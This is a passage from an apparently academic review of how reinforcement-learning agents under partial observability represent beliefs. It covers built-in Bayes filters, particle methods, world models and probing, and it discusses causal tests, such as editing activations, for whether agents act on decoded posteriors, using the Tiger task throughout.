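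Karkus and colleagues trained the network to copy an expert's actions. It never received the true positions, or the correct beliefs after the first step.

This structure guarantees that the memory contains probabilities, but not that they are accurate. The prediction step uses the same weights in every cell, so it can't represent a wall blocking a move in one cell but not in another. The network also learned different transition probabilities for its filter and its planner, although both describe the same robot. Karkus and colleagues say they want a good policy rather than a "correct" model. In the one episode they illustrate, the filter's belief still approximated the true belief reasonably well.

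In the Tiger task, training on actions or reward can leave a filter wrong. Suppose an agent has a built-in Bayes filter but must learn the accuracy of the hearings from reward alone. If it learned 65% instead of the correct 85%, then hearing the tiger on one side two more times than on the other would give a belief of 0.78 instead of 0.97. A policy that opened a door at any belief above 0.7 would still follow the optimal rule of waiting for a lead of two, so reward would not correct the filter. Training the filter to predict hearings would correct it, because two hearings agree 74.5% of the time and a filter that assumes 65% accuracy predicts 54.5%. This requires episodes with at least two hearings, since the filter predicts that the first hearing will be on the left half the time whatever accuracy it assumes.

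To see what the filter contributed, Karkus and colleagues replaced it with an LSTM and kept the planner. They also tested two networks with neither the filter nor the planner. The table gives the percentage of episodes in which the robot reached its goal.

| Task | QMDP-net | LSTM instead of filter | Convolutional network and LSTM | Simple recurrent network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New 30×30 grids | 98.6 | 22.2 | 19.4 | 16.4 |
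| New 29×29 mazes | 98.0 | 9.8 | 9.2 | 9.8 |
| Hallway2, a benchmark maze | 82.9 | 82.8 | 77.8 | 68.0 |
| The same grid every time | 98.6 | 97.0 | 98.4 | 98.0 |

The filter mainly helped the networks generalise to new maps, though not to all of them. It made a large difference on the new grids and mazes, but almost none on Hallway2, which was also new to them, or on the familiar grid, where a network can learn a good route directly.

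QMDP-net also outperformed the expert, a planner that had the true model but succeeded in only 63.2% of the mazes. When turning left was best from some possible positions and turning right from others, staying put looked best on average, so the expert often got stuck. When Karkus and colleagues gave it false penalties for staying put and turning right, its success rate rose to 93.0%. A wrong model can thus improve performance by compensating for a weakness in planning. QMDP-net lost its advantage over the expert when its training demonstrations included failures.

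### Particles in a learned model

Igl, Zintgraf and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Variational Reinforcement Learning for POMDPs*, let the agent learn its own hidden variables. Its belief is a set of 15 or 30 particles, each with a recurrent memory h, a sampled variable z and a weight w. At each step, the agent redraws the particles in proportion to their weights. For each one, it samples a new z from a network q that receives the latest observation, and then updates h using z, the last action and the observation. The new weight is

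w = p(z | h, a) p(o | h, z, a) ÷ q(z | h, a, o)

where h is the particle's memory before the update. The numerator is larger for particles that fit the learned model and the observation, and the denominator corrects for having used the observation to choose z. A second recurrent network condenses the particles into one vector for the policy. Training rewards the agent for good actions and also for a model that makes its observations probable.

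Even this extra requirement doesn't make the particles spread out as the true posterior does. In this paper's version of Mountain Hike, the agent observes its position with noise of variance up to 3 in each direction, and its moves add noise of variance 0.25. A Kalman filter gives the exact posterior, whose variance settles at 0.75 at the highest noise level. But every particle's h receives every observation, so each could store the Kalman filter's estimate and predict the next observation as well as any model can. The particles could then all be identical and show no uncertainty about position.

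Igl and colleagues found that an agent with one particle did worse than an agent with several in one Atari game, which suggests that the particles differed there. Removing the observation loss also hurt performance. They conclude that the particles approximate a belief state under the learned model, but their evidence is the agent's performance, not a comparison with an exact posterior.

### Latent distributions in world models

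A world model predicts what will happen after an agent's actions, so that the agent can plan with it. Two well-known agents, PlaNet and Dreamer, use a recurrent state-space model. *KalMamba* (2024) describes how this model splits its state into a deterministic memory h and a random part s:

hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, sₜ₋₁)

sₜ ~ p(sₜ | hₜ)

When an observation arrives, another network computes a new distribution for s, and the model samples from it. That distribution is not a full belief about the environment, because it depends on the values of s that the model sampled earlier. For example, if a model has learned that the tiger never moves and it samples "left" after hearing the tiger once, its distribution at the next step will assign probability 1 to "left". The correct probability of 0.85 appears only across many runs.

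*On Uncertainty in Deep State Space Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Becker and Neumann, 2022) shows that the usual training method also distorts what these models learn. In the paper's example, someone says there is a hamster in a box, and then a cat jumps out. The person probably lied, but this training method doesn't allow later observations to change an earlier belief, so the model learns that hamsters can turn into cats. In the Tiger task, such a model might learn that the tiger sometimes changes doors. If it learned a 0.1 chance of a change, its belief in "left" after hearing left and then right would be 0.38 instead of 0.5.

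Becker and Neumann tested this in a linear task with normally distributed noise, where they could compute exact posteriors. The usual method significantly overestimated how random the transitions were. A method that let later observations revise earlier beliefs recovered the correct value.

### Memory trained through a decoder

Moreno, Humplik and colleagues objected in *Neural belief states for partially observed domains* (2018) that state-space models of this kind provide only single samples, not a full belief. They attached a decoder to a recurrent network and trained the decoder to output p(s | h), the distribution of the true state given the memory. The decoder works like a probe, except that its loss also changes the memory. Training can therefore reduce both the information lost from memory and the decoder's fitting error. These add up to the excess log loss, which is zero only when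 the decoder outputs the exact posterior, so the true posterior is the training target. The method needs a simulator that provides the true state during training.

The decoder's form can still prevent it from representing the exact posterior. In one task, a robot has to discover a hidden sequence of up to four numbered tiles, each next to the one before. The decoder gives a separate distribution for each place in the sequence, so it can't represent the second tile's dependence on the first.

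Moreno and colleagues' other task was a small version of Pac-Man in which the agent saw only the 5×5 block of cells around it. They trained a new decoder on the memories of three agents with the same architecture. It predicted the full state best from the agent trained with true states, less well from the one trained to reconstruct its observations, and worst from the one trained on reward alone. Training with true states also led to significantly higher rewards, while training to reconstruct observations gave only modest gains.

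### Uncertainty vectors and stored probabilities

*Belief-State RWKV for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (Xiao, 2026) proposes a simpler design based on RWKV, a recurrent architecture for sequences. The policy receives two vectors computed from the memory, μ for what the agent believes and Σ for how uncertain it is. The basic version learns both from reward alone, which doesn't even determine the scale of Σ. If Σ were ten times larger and the policy's weights on it ten times smaller, the agent would act the same way.

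Xiao's pilot experiment used a simplified recurrent network. Each episode has a hidden label, +1 or −1, and the agent receives readings of the label plus noise. The noise level σ is also hidden and varies between episodes. The agent can wait, losing 0.05, or guess, gaining 1 if right and losing 1 if wrong. The policy receives a running mean and running measures of uncertainty, but these measures can easily track the spread of the readings instead of uncertainty about the label. With σ = 1.2, for example, the variance of the readings stays near 1.44 however many arrive. The posterior over the label becomes more certain, since for a known σ the log odds of +1 are twice the sum of the readings divided by σ². One reading of 1 gives +1 a probability of 0.80, and ten readings that average 1 make it practically certain.

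*Uncertainty Representations in State-Space Layers for Deep Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (Luis, 2024) constrains the update more tightly by using a Kalman filter as a network layer. The layer's variances follow Bayes' rule for its own linear model. But Luis also trains the layer only to maximise reward, which doesn't guarantee that its linear model matches the task.

Even stored probabilities may not be posteriors. *Belief Memory* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives language-model agents a memory that keeps several possible conclusions, such as "the service has failed" and "the service is temporarily limiting requests", each with its own probability. Supporting evidence of strength Δ changes a probability from p to 1 − (1 − p)(1 − Δ), up to 0.99, and evidence for a competing conclusion reduces it to 0.25. In the Tiger task, hearing the tiger ten times on the left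 and then once on the right would leave "left" at 0.25, although its true posterior would be above 0.999. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that their values aren't posterior probabilities. The memory still had the best average performance on their two benchmarks.

Each design therefore needs its own checks:

| Design | What training fits | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes filter in the network | Expert actions | The learned probabilities, and the belief against an exact filter's |
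| Particles in a learned model | Reward and observations | Whether the particles differ, and whether their spread matches the posterior's |
| World-model latent distribution | Observations, given sampled earlier states | The spread over many sampled histories, not just one |
| Memory with a state decoder | True states | Calibration in new episodes, and which dependencies the decoder can express |
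| Uncertainty vector | Reward | Whether it follows the posterior's spread when the amount and quality of evidence vary separately |

### Well-tuned recurrent agents

Igl and colleagues' particle agent outperformed an ordinary recurrent agent in Mountain Hike, and the gap widened as the noise increased. They also tested both agents on ten Atari games in which each frame had a 50% chance of being blank. The particle agent did significantly better on five games, including Pong (18.2 against 6.3), and slightly but significantly worse on one.

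Ni, Eysenbach and Salakhutdinov (2021) argue in *Recurrent Model-Free RL Can Be a Strong Baseline for Many POMDPs* that recurrent baselines in such comparisons are often badly tuned. They tuned their own and tested them in 21 environments from the papers that introduced six specialised methods. The recurrent agents did at least as well as the specialised ones in 18. They beat VRM, which learns a variational model of the dynamics, in six of eight tasks that hid a simulated robot's positions or velocities. They also beat variBAD, which learns a representation of the current task, when a simulated cheetah had to find out which way to run, but lost to it in similar tasks with an ant and a humanoid.

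Some tuning decisions had large effects. In one ant task, changing the learning algorithm raised the return from 311 to 2,124. In another task, shortening the training sequences from 64 steps to 5 raised the return from 121 to 264, enough to overtake VRM. Agents that shared one recurrent network between the policy and the value estimate failed to learn two simple tasks, and Igl and colleagues' baseline used a shared network. Ni and colleagues didn't rerun the comparison between that baseline and the particle agent, so it's unclear how much of the particle agent's advantage came from the baseline's shared network.

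These results are strong evidence that good performance often doesn't require a belief module. They don't show that the recurrent agents had learned beliefs, because Ni and colleagues measured only performance. Many of the tasks also involve little lasting uncertainty. For example, an agent can work out a hidden velocity from a few recent positions. Some agents that received the hidden state directly did worse than the recurrent agents, probably because Ni and colleagues had not tuned them separately. A higher return therefore doesn't mean that an agent has better information about the hidden state.

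### Comparisons under noise and limited evidence

Representing uncertainty explicitly should help most when the quality of the evidence varies. Luis reports that Kalman layers outperformed other kinds of memory in tasks where reasoning about uncertainty was essential. In Xiao's tests at the noise levels used in training, the agent with an uncertainty vector had an average return of 0.919, compared with 0.924 for the agent with an ordinary recurrent summary. On noisier episodes than either had trained on, the averages were 0.650 and 0.643. The error margins, from three training runs each, were 0.015 and 0.011, so these figures don't establish a benefit.

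Tan and Xu's agent learns a model of the task, tracks its belief with particles and uses both to plan. They compared it with two recurrent agents on simulated robots with hidden positions or velocities. It was competitive early in training and did particularly well on the ant, but it struggled with the cheetah when positions were hidden. Tuning mattered here too. The first version's ant policy collapsed in longer runs until Tan and Xu made several changes, most importantly updating the policy less often. They don't claim their method is better than recurrent agents after long training. In a separate test on a Tiger task, increasing the number of particles from 8 to 512 reduced the filtering error from 0.144 to 0.012. More particles bring the belief closer to the posterior under the agent's model but can't correct errors in the model.

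In *Particle Belief Representations for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, Gupta, Crowe and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by supplying the belief from outside the agent. In their Ant Tag tasks, a four-legged robot has to catch a moving target that it can see only from nearby. A particle filter tracks the target, using a model of its motion that is supplied in advance. In Odd–Even, the agent receives the exact posterior over a hidden integer from 1 to 50 and has to name the integer. Gupta and colleagues kept the belief and the learning algorithm fixed and varied how they converted the particles into an input for the policy. The table gives success rates for three of the ten inputs they tried. Deep Sets is a network that processes each particle separately and adds up the results.

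| Task | Mean and covariance | Deep Sets | Recent observations, no belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant Tag | 55% | 85% | 2% |
| Lantern Ant Tag (shorter view) | 32% | 59% | 0% |
| Hideout Ant Tag (two possible dens) | 29% | 75% | 73% |
| Odd–Even | 31% | 31% | 26% |

In Hideout Ant Tag, the target may be in either of two dens, and entering a wrong site ends the episode. Gupta and colleagues placed the dens so that the mean and covariance of the belief never show which sites are safe, and agents given only those two summaries did badly. Reaching the 75% success rate doesn't require a full posterior, because the target is in the nearer den 74% of the time. The agent with no belief input did almost as well, but it was given the possible den locations and their probabilities.

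The Odd–Even results show that an exact posterior is not enough if the policy can't use it well. Pretraining the Deep Sets encoder to predict the probability of each integer raised success from 31% to 87%. Pretraining could also remove useful uncertainty. In Lantern Ant Tag, pretraining the encoder to predict the target's position, a point estimate, reduced success from 59% to 30%. These experiments had no recurrent baseline, and only the Ant Tag tasks included a baseline with a short window of observations, so they don't show that a particle belief is better than ordinary memory.

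### Performance, readability and calibration

A belief module can also have benefits besides performance. Gupta and colleagues point out that after a failure, investigators could check whether the belief was wrong or the policy made a poor decision. Engineers could also improve a sensor or filter without changing the policy. These benefits require a belief about labelled quantities, such as map cells or a target's position. The variables in Igl and colleagues' particles have no labels, so interpreting them requires a probe, as it does for ordinary memory.

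A readable belief can be badly calibrated. Xiao's calibration test measures how well the policy's preference between the two guesses matches how often it is right. The test doesn't use Σ directly, so it doesn't show whether Σ is accurate. Under the noisier conditions, the calibration error was 0.160 with the uncertainty vector and 0.164 with the ordinary summary. Training μ and Σ to match the exact posterior's mean and spread raised the error slightly, to 0.170, and lowered the return from 0.650 to 0.634. Xiao suggests that the extra training made the agent too specialised to the original noise levels.

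Better calibration can even reduce performance. Becker and Neumann found that world models overestimate the environment's randomness, and that this helps on standard benchmarks by making the models more robust to situations they haven't seen in training. Correcting the overestimate without adding another safeguard gave worse results. Their alternative estimates the environment's randomness with Kalman updates and uses a separate method to represent uncertainty due to limited training data. It matched the usual model on the standard tasks and outperformed it when objects blocked the view, observations were missing, or sensors reported at different rates.

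## Whether the agent uses the decoded information

Karkus and colleagues built a network whose planner uses the belief to weight the value of each action, so a change in the belief changes the values. An ordinary recurrent agent has no built-in step like this, so a probe may decode an accurate posterior from its memory even if the layers that choose actions use other information.

Suppose an agent in the Tiger task always listens twice and then opens the door opposite the last sound. Its memory stores both sounds, as +1 for left and −1 for right, so a linear probe recovers the exact posterior. After "right, left" the posterior is 0.5 and the agent should listen again, but it opens the right-hand door, which loses 45 on average. The probe would score just as well on an agent that had the same memory but acted optimally.

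To conclude from a probe's success that an agent believes what the probe decodes, we need four premises:

1. The memory contains the information.
2. The information is in a form that the rest of the network can read.
3. The agent's actions depend on it.
4. It can be wrong, and its errors explain some of the agent's wrong actions.

A probe that beats its baselines supports the first premise. It supports the second only to the extent that the probe resembles the layers that read the memory, and it doesn't support the third or fourth. The mutual information that Lambrechts and colleagues estimated supports only the first, because mutual information doesn't depend on how the memory encodes the belief. For the last-sound agent, the first two premises are true and the third is false.

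### The decoder's dictum

Neuroscientists often treat successful decoding as strong evidence of what brain activity represents. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, call this principle the "decoder's dictum" and argue that it is false. The usual defence of the dictum is that neurons can add up weighted inputs much as a linear classifier does, so whatever the classifier extracts should also be available to the next brain area.

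Ritchie and colleagues reply that even linear classifiers are "informationally greedy", meaning that they use any difference between the experimental conditions, whether or not the brain uses it. In one set of brain scans, classifiers decoded visual motion with 86% accuracy from the primary visual cortex but only 65% from V5/MT+, the area specialised for motion. Failed decoding can also mislead. Scans of some face-selective areas in macaques didn't reveal which face the animal saw, although recordings from single neurons show that these areas strongly represent identity.

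Some of these problems come from the scanner, which blurs the activity of many neurons together. A probe on an artificial agent avoids them because it can use the same activations that the policy receives. But the probe can still be greedy, since it may rely on a direction in memory that has no effect on the policy's output.

A correlation between the decoded information and behaviour doesn't show that the agent uses the information either. Ritchie and colleagues point out that a brain region can carry information that the brain doesn't use but that correlates with information it does use. For example, the last-sound agent's two hearings agree 74.5% of the time, and in those cases it opens the same door as the ideal policy.

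### Standards for representation and belief

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three criteria for saying that activations represent a property: the activations carry information about the property, the system uses that information for its task, and the activations can misrepresent the property. To test for use, an experimenter edits the activations so that every plausible probe becomes less certain about the property, while probes for other properties give nearly the same answers. If performance gets worse, the system was using the information. To test for misrepresentation, the experimenter moves the decoded value closer to the truth and checks whether performance improves.

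Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, ask what would count as a language model's belief that a sentence is true. They propose four standards, each of which a model can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- **Accuracy:** the decoded beliefs are mostly true on questions where the model should know the answer.
- **Coherence:** they are logically or probabilistically consistent, and rephrasing a sentence doesn't change them.
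- **Uniformity:** the same decoding method works across different subjects.
- **Use:** the model relies on them, as beliefs, in deciding what to output.

They argue that accuracy alone is too weak a test of belief. In earlier work, they examined probes that classified common facts as true or false with over 80% accuracy. Adding sentences with "not" reduced their accuracy to between 40% and 60%. The probes had apparently detected a property that coincided with truth only in the original sentences.

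These standards carry over to agents with some changes. A probe whose probabilities always sum to one is partly coherent by construction, so a fairer test would use separate probes. One probe could estimate the probability that the agent is in the north half of a maze, and others the probability that it is in each northern room. The room probabilities should add up to the first probe's estimate. Uniformity would require the same probe to work in new mazes, or in versions of the Tiger problem where listening is more or less accurate.

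The accuracy criterion needs the biggest change. Herrmann and Levinstein prefer accuracy to reasonableness (whether beliefs fit the evidence) because it is hard to say what a model should believe after reading much of the internet. They allow that reasonableness may suit models trained on synthetic data. In a task with known probabilities, the reasonable beliefs are exactly those of the ideal observer.

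This affects the fourth premise. After two hearings on the left, the tiger is on the right 3% of the time. In those cases, moving the decoded belief towards the truth would stop the agent from opening the tiger's door, so Harding's test would count 0.97 as a misrepresentation, even though the agent used its evidence correctly. A better test would move the belief towards the ideal posterior. For example, an agent that remembers only its last two hearings has a decoded belief of 0.97 after "right, left, left", when it should be 0.85. If lowering the belief to 0.85 made the agent listen instead of opening a door at an average loss of 6.5, the error in its belief would explain its mistaken action.

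Philosophers disagree about whether misrepresentation should be a separate criterion. *Representation in large language models* (2025) leaves it out, arguing that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything by itself. It also objects that tying representation to a particular task makes the resulting claims less general. Herrmann and Levinstein consider the criterion redundant because testing for use already involves switching representations to false values. That seems right about whether error is possible, but whether an agent's ordinary errors come from false beliefs still needs its own test.

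### "Belief state" as a technical term

An engineer might object that none of this is relevant, because in technical work such as *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (2024) and *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022), "belief state" is just the name of a statistic. On this view, asking whether an agent really believes the statistic is like asking whether a thermometer believes an average temperature.

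The objection is correct about the mathematics. We don't need a theory of belief to show that a memory predicts as well as the history or suffices for control. But the belief here is a statistic computed from a history and a model of the task, so a researcher can compute it even for an agent with no memory. Although it suffices for choosing the best action, that doesn't show what a trained network's actions depend on, which has to be tested.

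The technical and ordinary uses of "belief" can lead to opposite conclusions. The last-sound agent's memory determines the posterior, so it counts as an encoding of the belief state, but the agent doesn't act on that posterior. The memory of the agent that remembers two hearings isn't a sufficient statistic, yet we could reasonably say that this agent has a false belief and acts on it. The technical belief must also follow the Bayes filter over time, whereas Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether a language model's beliefs must change in any particular way.

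A researcher who has established only the technical claim cannot yet explain an action by what the agent believed. That explanation also needs the third premise, and the fourth if the action was a mistake. A less demanding concept than belief can avoid this requirement. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, counts a system as understanding a property if its internal model tracks real regularities, has a stable link to the target and supports reliable prediction, a standard that a network that never acts could meet.

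### Changing the belief in the Tiger task

The third premise is a claim about cause and effect, so the natural test is to change the decoded belief and see what the agent does. One option is to erase the belief. If a linear probe computes the log odds as L = w·h + c, where w is a vector of weights and c a constant, removing the part of h that lies along w makes L equal to c for every h. A common method repeats this with new linear probes until none succeeds, but Harding notes that it can leave the information available to a nonlinear probe and can also damage information about other properties. Erasure also tests only the vague prediction that performance will suffer.

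A sharper test sets the log odds to a chosen value L*:

h* = h + (L* − L) w ÷ ‖w‖²

This is the smallest edit that changes the probe's output to the new value. After the agent hears a sound on the left twice, L is 3.47, and setting L* to 0 moves the decoded belief from 0.97 to 0.5. Without the edit, an agent that follows the optimal policy would open the right-hand door. If it uses the decoded belief, it should listen instead after the edit.

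The agent should also keep listening for the right length of time. With a belief of 0.5, it needs a new lead of two, which takes at least two more hearings and 2.7 on average. If it opened the door after hearing the tiger on the left only once, the edit would probably have blocked one action without changing what the agent remembered.

Renewed listening is weak evidence by itself, because about 73% of an optimal agent's actions are listening. An edit that merely disrupted the agent might make it fall back on its most common action. The experimenter should therefore try several target beliefs:

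| Belief in "left" after the edit | Ideal next action | Quickest route to opening a door |
|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | Open the right-hand door | Immediately |
| 0.85 | Listen | One more hearing on the left |
| 0.50 | Listen | Two hearings on the same side |
| 0.15 | Listen | One more hearing on the right |
| 0.03 | Open the left-hand door | Immediately |

A trained agent may not follow the ideal policy. It might, for example, normally open a door after a single hearing. The right comparison for its edited behaviour is therefore its own unedited behaviour at each posterior, and any departure from the ideal policy is a separate finding.

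Another method, called patching, replaces the agent's memory with one recorded after a different history. After "left, left", the experimenter could insert the memory from "right, left", which follows the same latest sound but has a posterior of 0.5. The inserted memory is realistic because the agent produced it. But if it contains everything the agent carries forward, the agent must behave exactly as it does after "right, left", so the experimenter could learn the same thing by watching the agent without the swap. To test the decoded information, the experimenter has to transfer only the part of the memory that the probe reads. With one linear probe, that is the same edit as the formula above.

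Even this test can give a false positive. The last-sound agent's memory after "left, left" is (+1, +1). Setting the decoded belief to 0.03 changes the memory to (−1, −1), and the agent opens the left-hand door, as the ideal policy would, but it does so because the edit also reversed the last sound. Harding's requirement that other properties stay fixed is meant to prevent this. Changing (−1, +1) to (+1, −1) would expose the problem. This edit leaves the posterior at 0.5, so an agent that acts on the posterior should do the same thing before and after, but the last-sound agent switches doors.

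### False results from edits

Setting the belief to 0.5 changes the last-sound agent's memory from (+1, +1) to (0, 0), which no pair of hearings produces, so what the agent does next may reveal little about how it normally works. Some target beliefs cause the same problem. In the fixed Tiger task, no history gives a posterior of 0.7, so a memory edited to decode as 0.7 is one the agent has never had. Harding suggests comparing an edit's effects with those of random edits of the same size, which helps to identify general disruption.

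Harding also warns that backup mechanisms can cancel an edit. If an agent stores its lead in two places, changing one may have no effect even though the agent uses both. An edit to only one of an LSTM's two memory vectors could disappear at the next update. After an edit, researchers should use a new probe to check whether the old belief is still decodable from the rest of the memory, both immediately and a few steps later.

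The probe's direction is sometimes the wrong one to edit. In *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026) trained transformers to predict the next observation in the board game Othello and in Rayworld, where two moving discs appear as a one-dimensional image. They then edited the model's activations to represent a different board or disc position. They did this both along the probe's directions and with an inverse map, a network trained to produce activations from simulator states. They compared each new prediction with what a real simulator would produce, using an edit index that is −1 if the prediction still matches the original world and +1 if it matches the edited one.

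| Environment | Linear probe's score (1 is perfect) | Edit index, linear probe | Edit index, inverse map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Othello | 0.975 | +0.82 | +0.81 |
| Othello without flipping tokens | 1.000 | −0.95 | −0.93 |
| Rayworld | 0.872 | −0.10 | +0.59 |

The second row shows perfect decoding but almost no control. In that version of the game, the cell a token occupies determines its colour, so the model never has to represent colour separately. A probe also scored perfectly on an untrained network.

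In Rayworld, the probe read exactly the intended position after the edit, but the predicted image did not change to match. The inverse map succeeded, so it was possible to set the model's state even though the probe edit had failed. Brodjian and colleagues make a similar point with another Othello variant, in which colours still affect the legal moves. Edits fitted across the whole game all failed, but an inverse map fitted at a single move reached +0.86.

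Brodjian and colleagues conclude that the inverse map succeeded in Rayworld by writing a partial picture of the next frame into the model, not the positions of the discs. An edit can therefore change the output as intended without showing that the model normally computes with the variable the researcher had in mind.

They also made positions easier to edit by training a model to fix its internal state before it received the viewpoint for the next frame. In a version of Rayworld with a coarse, eight-pixel image, this raised the linear probe's edit index from +0.21 to +0.55. A state that has to work for many possible futures may therefore be more likely to take the form that a probe assumes.

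### Information that is present but unused

The clearest failure of the third premise comes from recurrent networks that store information they can't retrieve. Aquino-Michaels (2026), in *The Orthogonalized Read Is a Removable Training Scaffold for Recurrent Memory*, trained small networks on sequences containing pairs of symbols, a key and a value, among many distractors. When a key reappeared, the network had to give its value. Training runs typically stayed near chance, about 3% correct, for some time. Some then improved suddenly to over 90%, and the others never improved.

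Thirteen ordinary networks never improved and answered between 3% and 14% of queries correctly, but a linear decoder recovered the right value from their memory 52.3% of the time. When the decoder used the key of a different pair from the same sequence, its accuracy fell to 5.2%, so the memory linked particular keys to particular values. The comparison didn't include an untrained network, so it doesn't show how much of this storage was learned.

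The decoder also had an advantage because it received the internal key that the network had used to store each pair, whereas the network had to find the value from the query alone. Aquino-Michaels tried giving the networks the same advantage by replacing the query with the stored key, but this reduced the accuracy of successful networks from 93–97% to 19–40%. An intervention that breaks successful networks can't be used to diagnose the unsuccessful ones, which is why a test like this needs a positive control.

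Ravulapalli and Chadha found a similar gap in language models. Each prompt paired six names with tasks, added distracting words and then asked for one person's task. At the end of training, a model with 1.4 billion parameters answered wrongly in 272 of 400 trials. A probe on its activations identified the right task in 225 of those 272 trials, compared with about 45 expected from random guessing among the six tasks.

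When a model answers incorrectly even though its activations encode the correct answer, its output scores can still contain that information. Ravulapalli and Chadha give an example in which the correct answer is 0 or 1, and the model always gives answer 0 a score of 0. It gives answer 1 a score of −2 when the correct answer is 0 and −1 when it is 1. The model therefore always chooses 0, but the correct answer can be worked out from its scores. In their data, late in training, a decoder on the model's final activations and one on its output scores had almost the same log loss on the trials that the model got wrong, so the comparison didn't detect any loss of information between the two.

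They also edited the activations by adding a vector that pointed from the model's answer towards a different answer. The table shows how many errors this corrected.

| Training step | Errors | Towards the correct answer | Towards the probe's answer | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 324 | 9 | 3 | 5 |
| 8,000 | 298 | 239 | 56 | 12 |
| 143,000 | 271 | 241 | 174 | 21 |

Counting only the errors that steering corrects leaves out the correct answers that it makes wrong. At training step 8,000, steering towards the probe's answer lowered accuracy over all trials from 25.5% to 23.8%. By the end of training, it raised accuracy from 32.3% to 75.3%.

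The late result shows that the rest of the network can respond to the decoded answer when an edit makes it prominent enough. The edit was large, adding a vector half as long as the activation vector. Ravulapalli and Chadha caution that the unmodified model may not use the same direction. The response to the edit is evidence for the second premise, but the third concerns what the model does without an edit.

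### Causal tests in trained agents

Both of these studies concern recall of something in the input, not inference about a hidden state. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (Wang, Leong and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a causal test of belief for agents trained by reinforcement learning. They studied language-model agents doing simulated household tasks, including some trained on reward, and collected 100 cases in which an agent ignored what it had just observed. For example, an agent might see a knife on a table and then go looking for one. To measure an agent's belief, they added a yes-or-no question to its history and compared the scores it gave to "yes" and "no". On average, the agents formed a wrong expectation after acting, and the new observation barely corrected it.

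Wang and colleagues then added a true description of the environment to the agents' input text. The measured beliefs became correct, and the agents completed more tasks. This fits the view that false beliefs had caused the failures, but the experimenters changed the agents' input, not their memory. A true description would help any agent that could use it, even if the measured quantity had no influence on its actions.

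Mikulik and colleagues replaced the whole memory of recurrent agents with a state mapped from an optimal agent, and the output often changed. The change could have come from losing information other than the belief or from putting the network in an unfamiliar state. Editing only the decoded log odds of a trained Tiger agent, with the target beliefs and control edits described above, would help separate these explanations.

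## Information-seeking actions as evidence of tracked uncertainty

Researchers can look for tracked uncertainty in behaviour alone, by watching when an agent gives up reward to get more evidence. Unlike editing the agent's memory, this requires neither access to the memory nor a probe that has found the right direction. Suppose a Tiger agent opens a door after hearing "left, left" but listens again after "right, left". The latest sound is the same in both cases, so the difference in its actions must come from its memory. The difference also matches how sure the agent should be, since the posterior probability that the tiger is on the left is 0.97 after "left, left" and 0.5 after "right, left". An agent that reliably gives up reward for information when it should be unsure, and stops when it should be sure, must carry something that varies with its uncertainty.

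The argument from information-seeking actions is sound, but it shows only that something in the agent tracks uncertainty. That something might be a posterior, a count, or a learned reaction to a feature that usually accompanies uncertainty.

### What one more hearing is worth

The value of information is how much better an agent can expect to do if it learns something before it acts. If V(b) is the value of the best action at belief b, and b′ is the belief after observation o, then

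value of information = Σₒ Pr(o | b) V(b′) − V(b)

An agent should make an observation if the value of the information exceeds the cost of getting it. *Value of Information* (2026) applies this idea, which decision theorists developed in the 1960s, to language-model agents that can ask their users questions. It contrasts the value of information with information gain, which doesn't measure how much the decision matters.

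The two can differ sharply in the Tiger task. Suppose the agent can listen once more, for a reward of −1, before its last action.

| Belief in "left" | Information gain from one hearing (bits) | Value of one hearing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.39 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 0.21 | 5.7 |
| 0.97 | 0.05 | 0.9 |

At 0.85, another hearing raises the expected value of the last action from −1 to 4.7. At 0.97, opening the right-hand door already has an expected value of 6.7, and another hearing would raise that only to 7.6, which is less than the penalty for listening again would take away.

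In the first row, the agent knows nothing, so a hearing reduces its uncertainty the most. But that hearing is worthless by itself, because no single sound makes it safe to open a door. Two hearings together are worth 5.7 and carry a total penalty of 2. An agent that planned only one hearing ahead would therefore never start listening, however uncertain it was.

Choices like these show only roughly what an agent believes. One proof in *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) involves an agent that bets at even odds on what it will observe. The best bet is the same for every probability between 0.5 and 1, so it can't show whether the agent's belief is 0.6 or 0.9. Varying the stakes narrows the range. If a Tiger agent with one action left opens the right-hand door when the penalty is 50 but listens when it is 100, it is acting as if it assigns a probability between 0.82 and 0.90 to the tiger being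 on the left.

### Fixed habits and novelty bonuses

The last-sound agent always listens twice and then opens a door, so it would listen as many times as the optimal agent in the 74.5% of cases where the first two sounds agree. An agent that always listens three times and goes with the majority is even harder to distinguish from the optimal agent by averages. It listens 3 times per door, compared with an average of 2.7 for the optimal agent, and picks the right door 94% of the time, compared with 97%.

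The best way to expose such habits is to compare agreeing and conflicting evidence of equal length. After "left, left" and "right, left", the agent has spent the same amount, waited the same time and just heard the same sound. A fixed habit produces the same action after both. Other rules pass this test and need different ones:

| Rule | "Left, left" | "Right, left" | "Right, left, left" | "Left, left", 65% accuracy | "Left", penalty of 10 |
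|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listen twice, then open | Open | Open | Already opened | Open | Listen |
| Listen until the last two sounds agree | Open | Listen | Open | Open | Listen |
| Listen until one side leads by two | Open | Listen | Listen | Open | Listen |
| Weigh the posterior against the payoffs | Open | Listen | Listen | Listen | Open |

Only the last two columns distinguish the counter from an agent that combines the count with the accuracy of the hearings and the penalty for a mistake. These tests are fair only if the agent can tell that the accuracy or the penalty has changed. The experimenter could announce the value at the start of each episode, as in the frozen-probe test, and then change it without retraining the agent. Without the announcement, an agent might have a good posterior under its old model and carry on as before.

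Exploration can also come from a novelty bonus, an extra reward for unfamiliar observations. This requires a record of past observations but no estimate of where the tiger is. A simple test is to add a second listening action that carries the same penalty but plays an unfamiliar sound unrelated to the tiger. A novelty-driven agent should prefer the new action, at least at first, while an agent that listens to locate the tiger should ignore it.

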